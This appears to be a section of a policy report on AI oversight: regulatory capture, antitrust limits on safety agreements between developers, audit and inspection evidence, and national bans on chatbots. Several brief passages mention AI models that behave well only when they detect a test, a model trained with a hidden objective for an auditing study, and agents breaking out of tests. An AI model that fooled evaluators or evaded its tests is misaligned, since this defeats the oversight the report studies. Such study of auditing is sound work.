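Economists have long worried about this kind of dependence. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this argument to large technology companies. Those companies have a large stake in each rule, while the public's stake is divided among millions of people. Agencies that lack expertise also have to ask the industry for help. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should mostly avoid special laws for new technologies, because the largest companies are likely to shape those laws and can use them to keep rivals out.

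This argument is theoretical, and there is less direct evidence about AI. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues reach the agenda, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak rules or none, which is nearly the opposite of Dickinson's fear of special laws that protect large companies. But these are the opinions of a small group, and they can't show how often the influence changed a decision.

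In 2022, while the EU was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI told European officials that general-purpose systems like its own should not automatically count as high-risk. TIME reported in 2023 that some of the changes OpenAI had requested later appeared in the draft law. This might be regulatory capture, or OpenAI might have had a good point, since the same model can write poems or screen job applicants. The final Act imposed separate duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, so the company did not escape regulation.

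The best evidence of capture at the FAA was a record of managers overruling their own experts. AI overseers could create similar evidence by having technical staff write down their recommendations before managers meet the company. Anyone could later compare the recommendations with the decisions to see how often the company's view prevailed. Mehta also suggests that groups responding to warnings about AI be independent of the company that submitted the warning, with company experts taking part only in cases where they have no stake.

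Keeping overseers apart from developers can also make it harder to notice risks that developers share. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators looked mainly at whether each bank was sound and paid less attention to risks that many banks shared. Mehta fears the same mistake in AI. A trick that gets around the safeguards of one company's agent may also work on its competitors' agents, before any of them has finished its own review. An overseer that collected reports from every developer could notice this, but it would need closer relations with all of them.

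### When one government changes its mind

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers tell the federal government when they were training very powerful models, how they protected the model weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed rules in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but it never finalized the rules. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

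The reporting system had lasted less than 15 months when a single signature ended it. Mehta points out that the two Commerce Department bodies best placed to receive such reports now both lack the power to demand them. They are the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, and CAISI, the government's testing institute, which the administration reorganised in 2025 to focus more on standards and innovation.

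Other institutions were less fragile because they didn't depend on the federal reporting duty. CAISI's separate testing agreements with developers survived. The European Union's duty to report serious incidents comes from its own law, so an American president couldn't revoke it. California and New York later passed reporting laws. None of these fully replaced the federal system, which was meant to cover training runs before release and send the results to a national government with its own intelligence agencies. But if Europe had relied on American reports instead of writing its own law, it would have lost them the day the federal duty ended.

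An act of Congress would have been harder to undo than an executive order, but also much harder to pass. An overseer that depends on a foreign government's reports could ask developers to send it the same reports directly. This takes little effort while the arrangement works, and the overseer would keep getting the information if the other government withdrew.

### When a regulator misuses its power

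Developers can also become too dependent on a regulator. If a company needs a government's approval to release each model, officials can threaten to withhold it for reasons unrelated to safety.

Broadcasting licences gave American officials this kind of power. In September 1972, while The Washington Post was investigating the Watergate break-in, President Nixon said privately that the paper would have "damnable" problems renewing its television licences. Within a few months, groups that included several of Nixon's associates challenged the company's licences for two stations in Florida. The challenges failed, but the company had to pay for lawyers and its share price fell sharply. An official who wanted an AI model to avoid criticising the government could apply similar pressure by raising another safety question before each release.

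A government can also use its influence over developers to weaken another overseer. The Trump administration's temporary request that American companies withhold unreleased models from Britain's institute weakened the institute, whatever its motive. The companies had no legal duty to comply, but had good reasons not to annoy a government that buys their products and controls the export of the chips they use.

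Dickinson gives the risk of selective enforcement as another reason to prefer general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence. Courts apply these laws to everyone, so it would be harder to single out one AI company. But a court usually acts after someone has been harmed, which is too late if the harm is a pandemic. A regulator could instead have the power to act before release, within limits. It could be required to publish its tests for danger in advance and give written reasons for each refusal, and a court could hear an appeal within weeks. An official with a grudge would then have to show a judge which test the company had failed, and if it had failed one, the company would find it hard to claim persecution.

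## Safety agreements between competitors and the law against collusion

When companies stop competing, they can misuse their power over the public. Competition law, known as antitrust law in the United States, exists largely to prevent such collusion, which is one of Critch and Krueger's four pitfalls. But an agreement between companies to go slower or share data can look much the same whether it protects the public or exploits it.

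Suppose three developers are about to release better models and agree to wait three months. The models would have been worth $600 million to customers in that time. The delay saves the developers $200 million they would have spent on rushing, and none of them loses customers to the others. If extra testing during the delay prevents an expected $1 billion in damage, the public is $400 million better off. If the models were safe all along, the public loses $600 million. The developers gain $200 million in both cases, so a court can't tell from their support for the delay whether the danger was real.

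Companies have been accused of abusing this kind of cooperation before. In 1969 the US Justice Department alleged that the four main American carmakers had conspired to hold back pollution controls. The companies had shared patents and research on the equipment since the 1950s, supposedly for the public's benefit. According to the department, they had also agreed not to compete in developing and installing it. They settled without admitting guilt.

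### The tests in American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade", and anyone who sues under it has to prove that there was an agreement. A developer that decides by itself to hold back an AI model hasn't made an agreement, even if it has just seen a rival do the same. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model stop because they can see each other stop, so they would probably be within the law, though they might not be if they had agreed to stop.

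If there was an agreement, a court usually applies one of two tests, which Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies to AI:

- Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning illegal in themselves. Rivals may not fix prices, divide up customers or agree to produce less, and the court normally won't consider their reasons.
- Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. They look at what the agreement does to competition and ask whether its benefits outweigh the harm.

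Under the rule of reason, the only benefits that count in favour of a safety agreement are benefits to competition, such as better or cheaper products. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped members of the National Society of Professional Engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because the defence assumed that competition itself was unreasonable. AI developers that had agreed to slow down would therefore do better to argue that their agreement gives customers a more reliable product, rather than that racing is dangerous.

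The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can bring antitrust cases. Customers can also sue, and they can recover three times their losses. A friendly administration therefore can't protect a company completely.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk for some joint projects. Its supporters argued in the 1980s that fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology. Under the act, courts judge joint research, joint testing and the work of standards bodies by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of a project can limit their liability to actual damages, so a $100 million loss to customers would cost them $100 million instead of $300 million.

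The act might not protect an informal understanding between two AI laboratories, because it covers contracts to carry out a joint project. It also excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, and an agreement to delay releasing a model would probably do that.

### The European equivalents

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. It also covers looser coordination, and rivals can break the law by exchanging sensitive plans at a single meeting. Some agreements, called restrictions "by object", are unlawful because they are harmful by their nature, while others are unlawful only if they have harmful effects.

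This resembles the American division, but even a restriction by object can in principle be exempt from the ban. The companies must show that their agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains. The last condition would probably be the hardest to meet for a pact among all the leading developers.

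European law may be more open to arguments about public safety. For agreements with environmental or social aims, the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors allow companies to count benefits to the wider public if the customers affected are largely part of that public. Developers could try the same argument about preventing a catastrophe, since their customers would suffer from it too. A separate 2023 EU regulation automatically protects many joint research projects, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less.

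### Sharing reports of threats

Suppose a developer discovers that criminals have found a new way around its safeguards, and it warns its rivals. A court would look for commercial secrets in the warning, such as prices or launch dates, because these could help the companies avoid competing. It might also ask whether the companies sharing warnings exclude smaller developers that need them.

Felstead thinks sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC took a similar view of sharing information about cyberattacks.

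The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, runs an arrangement of this kind. In March 2025 it announced that all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats, and worrying new capabilities. Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works. The agreement shows that the companies' lawyers were willing to approve regular exchanges, but outsiders can't tell whether any warning has prevented an attack.

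### Testing each other's models

Here a court would look for signs that the testers had learned about a rival's future products and adjusted their own prices or launches. Felstead rates the risk of joint testing as low too, but notes that a company with access to a rival's unreleased model might infer commercially sensitive facts from it. If the model is nearly finished, a tester can guess roughly when it will go on sale and how good it will be.

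OpenAI and Anthropic avoided most of this problem in 2025 by testing only each other's public models. Each ran its own safety tests, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August:

- OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models declined much less often but made more mistakes.
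- OpenAI also found the Claude models easier to talk out of their safety rules than its own reasoning models.
- Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with simulated misuse.
- Anthropic saw some tendency to flatter users in models from both companies, with OpenAI's o3 as the main exception.

These results are useful because a company that writes its own tests may miss failures it didn't think of. But customers were already using the models, so the findings couldn't delay their release. Felstead wants legal protection partly so that developers can examine each other's models earlier.

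### Adopting a common safety standard

A safety standard can harm competition by shutting out a rival. In the 1980s, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies.

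Leading AI developers could do something similar by requiring every developer to employ a security team that only a large company could afford. A ban on publishing model weights would be harder to judge, because it would remove competitors that give their models away but might also prevent misuse.

A standard can also become a limit that competitors agree not to exceed. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met for years to discuss AdBlue, a fluid that helps clean diesel exhaust. In 2021 the European Commission found that they had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million and spared Daimler, which had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tank. By the same logic, AI developers could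 agree on a minimum number of safety tests but not a maximum.

Lawyers see the risk as manageable if the procedure is fair. The Commission's guidelines treat a standard as generally acceptable if anyone affected can take part, the process is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can get access to the standard on fair terms. Voluntary compliance is a problem for safety because the most reckless company may ignore the standard. A government can solve this by making the standard compulsory.

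The standards meetings planned under the White House Accord raise the same issues. Six companies that met alone would have trouble showing that the process was open, and the president's approval wouldn't give them antitrust immunity. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies, which argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support prices. Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass AI safety laws without shielding the leading companies from competition.

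### Delaying a release together

A joint delay carries the highest risk, because customers have to wait for a better product and a court might see a plain agreement to restrict output. But the details matter. In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should pause and others working on similar models should do the same. Felstead assesses four versions of the idea:

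| Version | How the pause works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure but with no promise | Little |
| Contract | Developers promise each other to pause if a model fails | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure | Uncertain |
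| Legal requirement | A law or regulation requires the pause | None |

The shared auditor doesn't remove the problem, because one company's failed test still stops another company's work. But developers could point out that courts sometimes apply the rule of reason when a product couldn't exist without cooperation. Rival football teams, for instance, have to agree on the rules of the game. An auditor with objective tests and no discretion would make this argument more convincing.

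Competition law is strictest about agreements to limit the pace of AI development, which are also the agreements that could help most. In Gan's model, a common rule on pace lowers the risk of catastrophe far more than restraint by a single developer. A contract between developers to follow such a rule might be illegal, but the same rule would be lawful if a government imposed it.

#### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

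On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business responded favourably in public the same day. Six days later, four AI subscribers sued the companies, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. The subscribers argue that the slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

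The plaintiffs say the companies' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They have no leaked emails or secret minutes and rely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the company didn't need to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

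The plaintiffs complain that the companies want to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to any company slowing down by itself, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They cite a July statement in which AI company employees described strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs use this to suggest that the companies had a motive to collude, though safety advocates cite the same pressure as a reason to coordinate.

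The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Four executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything, and each might still be waiting for the others to act first. The several weeks of joint work could be stronger evidence if the companies discussed pace or release dates. As of 3 October, no court had allowed the case to proceed on behalf of all subscribers (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

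A company can get into legal trouble by publicly proposing an agreement to a rival, even if the rival never accepts. In 2004 an executive of Valassis, which distributed newspaper coupons, told investors that the company would stop undercutting its only major rival if the rival did the same. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude under a separate law on unfair competition, and Valassis settled in 2006. A developer therefore takes less legal risk if it announces its plans without making them conditional on its rivals' agreement.

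### Whether antitrust law is a barrier or an excuse

AI companies have asked for legal clarity for years. In 2024, Anthropic urged regulators to explain what safety coordination the law already allows. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies later approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. By "moat-digging", the administration meant an attempt to keep competitors away. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

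The companies' conduct supports the critics on some points. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share warnings, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, without any special antitrust exemption. Antitrust law also does not stop a developer from delaying its own model or spending more on safety. If a developer blames the law for a hasty release, the cause was probably competitive pressure.

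The companies do have a point about joint delays, however. The lawsuit arrived within a week of Amodei's essay, and even a weak case can require years of legal work. Felstead thinks most genuine safety cooperation would survive in court, but uncertainty can still deter it, especially if a company's lawyers weigh a definite legal bill against an uncertain public benefit.

American authorities have done little to reduce this uncertainty. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In March 2026 a White House official, Ryan Baasch, said antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). But his reason was that at least five leading developers kept overtaking each other, which offers little reassurance to companies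 that want to pause that competition temporarily.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of unnamed antitrust experts about agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One cited the 1978 engineers case as a reason not to let agencies weigh competition against safety at all, since companies might then ask them to weigh other social goals too. Another thought the developers' incentives were the real problem and that the government should regulate AI in advance.

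### Safe harbours and the fear of a cartel

A safe harbour is a rule that protects companies as long as they meet stated conditions. Congress created one in 2015, when it exempted companies from antitrust law for exchanging information to prevent or investigate cyberattacks. A May 2025 draft from the Law Reform Institute would likewise exempt companies that exchange information and assistance concerning the risks of the most advanced AI models. Under the draft, the Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct, which would limit the damage if companies abused the exemption.

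Felstead supports this draft and suggests extending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to safety pauses. A pause would have to respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time, and go through a transparent process that others could review. New agency guidelines could protect joint safety research more quickly, though they wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

The old guidelines would have covered few projects among the leading developers. They offered a safety zone for joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. With five leading developers, a project could include at most two of them and still qualify.

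Congress has considered a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill in July 2026 to let these companies share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

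The main objection is that an exemption could protect a cartel. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. This seems a much bigger problem for agreements on pace than for shared warnings. Five companies with permission to hold back better models could raise prices, which they couldn't easily do just by telling each other about a new hacking method. If Congress does allow joint pauses, a public body should probably decide when they start and end, because the companies could profit from continuing to find reasons for them.

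Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department in advance, through its business review procedure, and learn whether the department currently intends to challenge it. Several of the Chamber's experts favoured this route, and one stressed that the answers would have to be prompt. In March 2020 the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer requests about COVID-19 and public health within seven days, and they could make a similar promise for AI safety. Private plaintiffs could still sue after a favourable letter, but the letter would give developers and the public a written account of what the companies planned to do.

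### Passing information through a neutral intermediary

Rivals can lower the risk further by sharing safety information through an intermediary instead of directly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers need a third party, either a government or a private governance body, to pass this information on. Felstead, by contrast, thinks that much direct exchange would be lawful and that laboratories can work together more deeply without a go-between. An intermediary is most useful when a report mixes safety facts with commercial ones.

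Suppose a developer writes: "Our next model, due in March for large business customers, helped a tester get around a bank's login system." The intermediary could send the other developers a description of the method and a way to detect it, but leave out the launch date and the customers. A good system would have several safeguards:

- A standard form asks about the attack, the harm and the defence, and has no space for prices, customers or plans.
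- Staff who work for none of the developers check each report and remove anything commercial.
- Only security and safety staff at the other companies receive it, not people who set prices or schedule releases.
- The intermediary keeps a record of every message, which a competition authority can inspect.

In 2014 the Justice Department said it did not intend to challenge a plan by the security company CyberPoint for a platform where companies could share data about cyberattacks. The data was technical, and the plan included safeguards against sharing competitive secrets.

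Statistics need different treatment, because readers can sometimes use them to work out what a single developer reported. If two developers report how many times their agents broke out of tests and the intermediary publishes an average of 12, a developer that reported 4 knows that its rival reported 20. For many years, American agencies used a rule of thumb for surveys of prices and wages in health care. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each figure had to combine data from at least five contributors, with none supplying more than a quarter. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, but it would be a sensible model for an annual table of AI incidents. It wouldn't suit warnings about attacks in progress, which can't wait three months.

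Removing names from a report may not hide who sent it. If only one developer is known to have a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, rivals will guess who sent the report.

The intermediary can also become part of a cartel. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for European makers of plastic additives and supplied them with data on each other's sales. It made no additives, but in 2015 the EU's highest court confirmed that the European Commission could fine it for helping the cartel. An AI intermediary that told each developer when the others planned to release their models would run a similar risk, even if it called the message a safety notice.

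## What an overseer can do without cooperation

A safety agreement between developers can turn into a cartel, and an agreement between governments can end when one of them changes its mind. A government that relies on its own legal powers avoids both problems because it doesn't need a promise from anyone. It can demand documents, inspect companies without warning, require licences, ban products, let people sue for harm and protect employees who report wrongdoing. But each power works only if somebody already knows, for example, which company to ask or what a violation looks like.

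### Six powers and what they require

A regulator that demands documents has to know roughly what to ask for. It can request every hacking test of a model already on sale, but it may not think to ask about a model it has never heard of. The penalty for refusing to answer must also be worse for the company than the consequences of answering. In September, Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a legally binding request for information. Anyone visiting the site could see that it had no age checks. But if the company could have hidden the violation by not answering, and these were the only fines, it would have saved £670,000. British law allows much larger fines for ignoring a request, up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

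Inspectors who arrive without warning need an address, a legal right to enter and a clear idea of what to look for. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that federal workplace inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. A judge can issue one without evidence against that particular employer if the inspection follows a neutral plan, such as choosing workplaces at random within a dangerous industry. An inspector visiting an AI developer could check whether its test environment can reach the internet, but it would be much harder to judge during the visit whether a model could help someone design a virus.

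Under licensing, a company must prove that a product meets the rules before selling it. China has required something similar for many public chatbots since 2023. The regulator needs to know who must apply and to have a test that applicants can't cheat. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected a laboratory test and fully controlled emissions only during it. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and found them many times above the legal limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the cheating in September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without a proper explanation. An AI model that behaves well only when it detects a test could fool a licensing agency in the same way.

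A ban requires the least inside knowledge, because the government only has to see that a product is doing harm and know how to keep it out. A ban is easiest to enforce on a service that runs on the company's own computers, since internet providers and app stores can block access, but a government can hardly recall a model people have already downloaded.

People who sue have to know they were harmed and who did it. A lawsuit can then uncover much more. Minnesota's case against the tobacco industry, which ended in 1998, forced the companies to hand over about 35 million pages of documents. But lawsuits are a weak deterrent to catastrophes that would bankrupt the company responsible. Suppose a company worth $50 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $500 million.

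Whistleblowers can supply the knowledge an overseer needs to use its other powers. In September 2015 Erika Cheung, a former laboratory worker at the blood-testing company Theranos, wrote to the federal agency that oversees laboratories. Inspectors visited that autumn and found problems that put patients in danger. The agency needed to know very little beforehand, but Cheung had to recognise the problem, know where to report it and accept the risk of a lawsuit. California's AI law bans developers from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks, but its special protections cover only staff whose work involves managing such risks, even though an engineer in another department might notice something just as serious.

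### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Governments that have too few inspectors often require companies to hire private auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tests what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit.

The experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant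 cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants. They left 240 under the old system and made four changes for the other 233, chosen at random:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
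4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in boiler smoke), but the engineers found that 59% did.

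| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that engineers found in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new one. These firms were more truthful where honest reports no longer lost them business, so the improvement didn't come just from recruiting more honest auditors.

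Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few plants with extreme readings account for part of this difference, and capping those readings cuts it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to lead to a severe penalty. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

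The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but the benefits figure depends on uncertain estimates of the harm from pollution.

### Random inspections in California

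Governments can also send their own inspectors. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't.

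In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that workplace inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, and that the improvement seemed to last at least five years. The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of employers' own injury records. Inspectors often make employers keep better records, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even when the workplace has become safer. An AI regulator should expect the same problem, because a developer that reports more incidents after an inspection may only have started recording them properly.

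The inspections had no detectable effect on jobs. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. The best estimate was a 2.7% rise in employment, with a plausible range from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise. The estimate for sales was much less precise, ranging from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise, so inspections could have caused a fairly large loss of sales. Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years.

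These were small, single-site companies, and the study did not measure whether the chance of an inspection made other companies more careful. The inspectors also knew what hazards to look for, such as a missing guard on a machine, whereas an AI inspector may have no comparable signs of the gravest risks. The California results are probably a better guide to ordinary precautions at AI developers, such as protecting model weights from theft and keeping test environments isolated, than to those risks.

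A regulator needs very little information to choose workplaces for inspection at random, but it can choose better with more. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a later study by the same researchers of a federal programme that targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Inspections again reduced serious injuries at the inspected workplaces by about 9%. The researchers estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by using its data to predict where inspections would help most.

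### What AI auditors lack

The companies that signed the White House Accord are in much the same position as the plants under Gujarat's old system, since each hires its own outside auditor and can pick one it expects to be lenient. New York City has a similar arrangement. Since 2023 it has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year, and the employer or its software supplier picks the auditor. Public testing institutes come closer to Gujarat's new system:

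| Change in Gujarat | White House Accord | New York City hiring law | British and American testing institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else picks the auditor | No | No | Yes, but a developer can refuse to take part |
| A central fund pays the auditor | Not required | No | Yes, taxpayers pay |
| Others repeat a random sample of the work | Not required | No | No, but both institutes sometimes test the same model |
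| Accurate auditors earn more | Not required | No | No |

The accord's signatories could make the first two changes, paying into a common fund and letting a public body assign the auditors, even without better ways to measure AI risk. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody checks the auditor's work, a company can still secretly pay for a favourable report.

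Checking an audit of an AI model is harder than checking a pollution reading. The engineers in Gujarat checked the auditors' readings with the same instruments, at the same chimney or drain. A second auditor can repeat a hacking test on a model, but the score depends partly on how hard the testers try. Neither auditor can measure the chance that the model will help cause a catastrophe. A bonus for matching the second auditor would reward agreement even if both had missed the same danger.

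One solution is to plant a flaw and see whether the auditor finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate. Three teams, which could examine the model's internal workings and training data, found the objective. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. A public body could test auditors this way before letting them work, although an auditor that finds planted flaws might still miss a kind that nobody has thought of.

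The small number of AI developers makes random checks less effective too. Suppose someone checks one audit in five. An auditor who falsifies reports on ten plants has an 89% chance of facing at least one check, but an auditor with a single AI company as a client has only a 20% chance. With so few developers, it would make sense to check every audit. AI auditors might also need to stay with the same company for several years, because they would take time to learn how its systems work.

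Honest audits achieved results in Gujarat because the regulator could close plants and cut off their power, and had done so. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had lost its utilities at least once. The accord sets no penalties. Some of the worst companies may also avoid audits altogether. About 30% of Gujarat's plants submitted no audit report in a typical year, and the dirtiest plants under the old system seem to have been especially likely to submit none. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study of New York City's law and found published audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether it covers them, so outsiders often can't tell a violation from an exemption.

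### When one country acts alone

Several governments have used their own powers against AI products without waiting for others, and Italy's data protection authority was among the first. On 31 March 2023 it announced an order barring OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI explained more clearly how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age.

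Other Italian orders achieved less. In February 2023 the authority acted against Replika, an AI companion app, partly to protect children. Two years later it fined the developer €5 million and found that the app's age checks were still inadequate. In January 2025 it ordered a block on the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had replied to its questions by saying that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the company's open models from other websites.

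The largest set of separate national actions came in January 2026. People were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images and posting them on X, Musk's social network. xAI limited image generation to paying users, which critics thought inadequate (Fortune, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, 2026). Indonesia then blocked Grok, and Malaysia did the same a day later. Malaysia's regulator had already written to X, and complained that X's replies relied on users to report abuse and did not address the risks in the tool's design, according to Marketing-Interactive. The Philippines announced its own ban on 15 January, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore.

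Malaysia and the Philippines restored access to Grok after X agreed to safety measures, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X promised to obey Indonesian law, according to Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2026).

| Government and product | First formal step | Outcome | Time taken |
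|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | Order announced on 31 March 2023 | Service back on 28 April | 28 days |
| Indonesia, Grok | Block on 10 January 2026 | Return announced on 1 February | 22 days |
| Malaysia, Grok | Block on 11 January 2026 | Access back by 25 January | At most 14 days |
| Philippines, Grok | Ban announced on 15 January 2026 | Access back by 25 January | At most 10 days |
| Britain, Grok on X | Investigation opened on 12 January 2026 | Still open on 14 October | More than 9 months |

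Britain started just as quickly. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. In October it narrowed its formal investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. The formal investigation is slower because Ofcom has to collect evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before it reaches a final one. These steps protect companies from hasty or biased decisions, but an AI model may be out of date before the regulator has finished investigating it.

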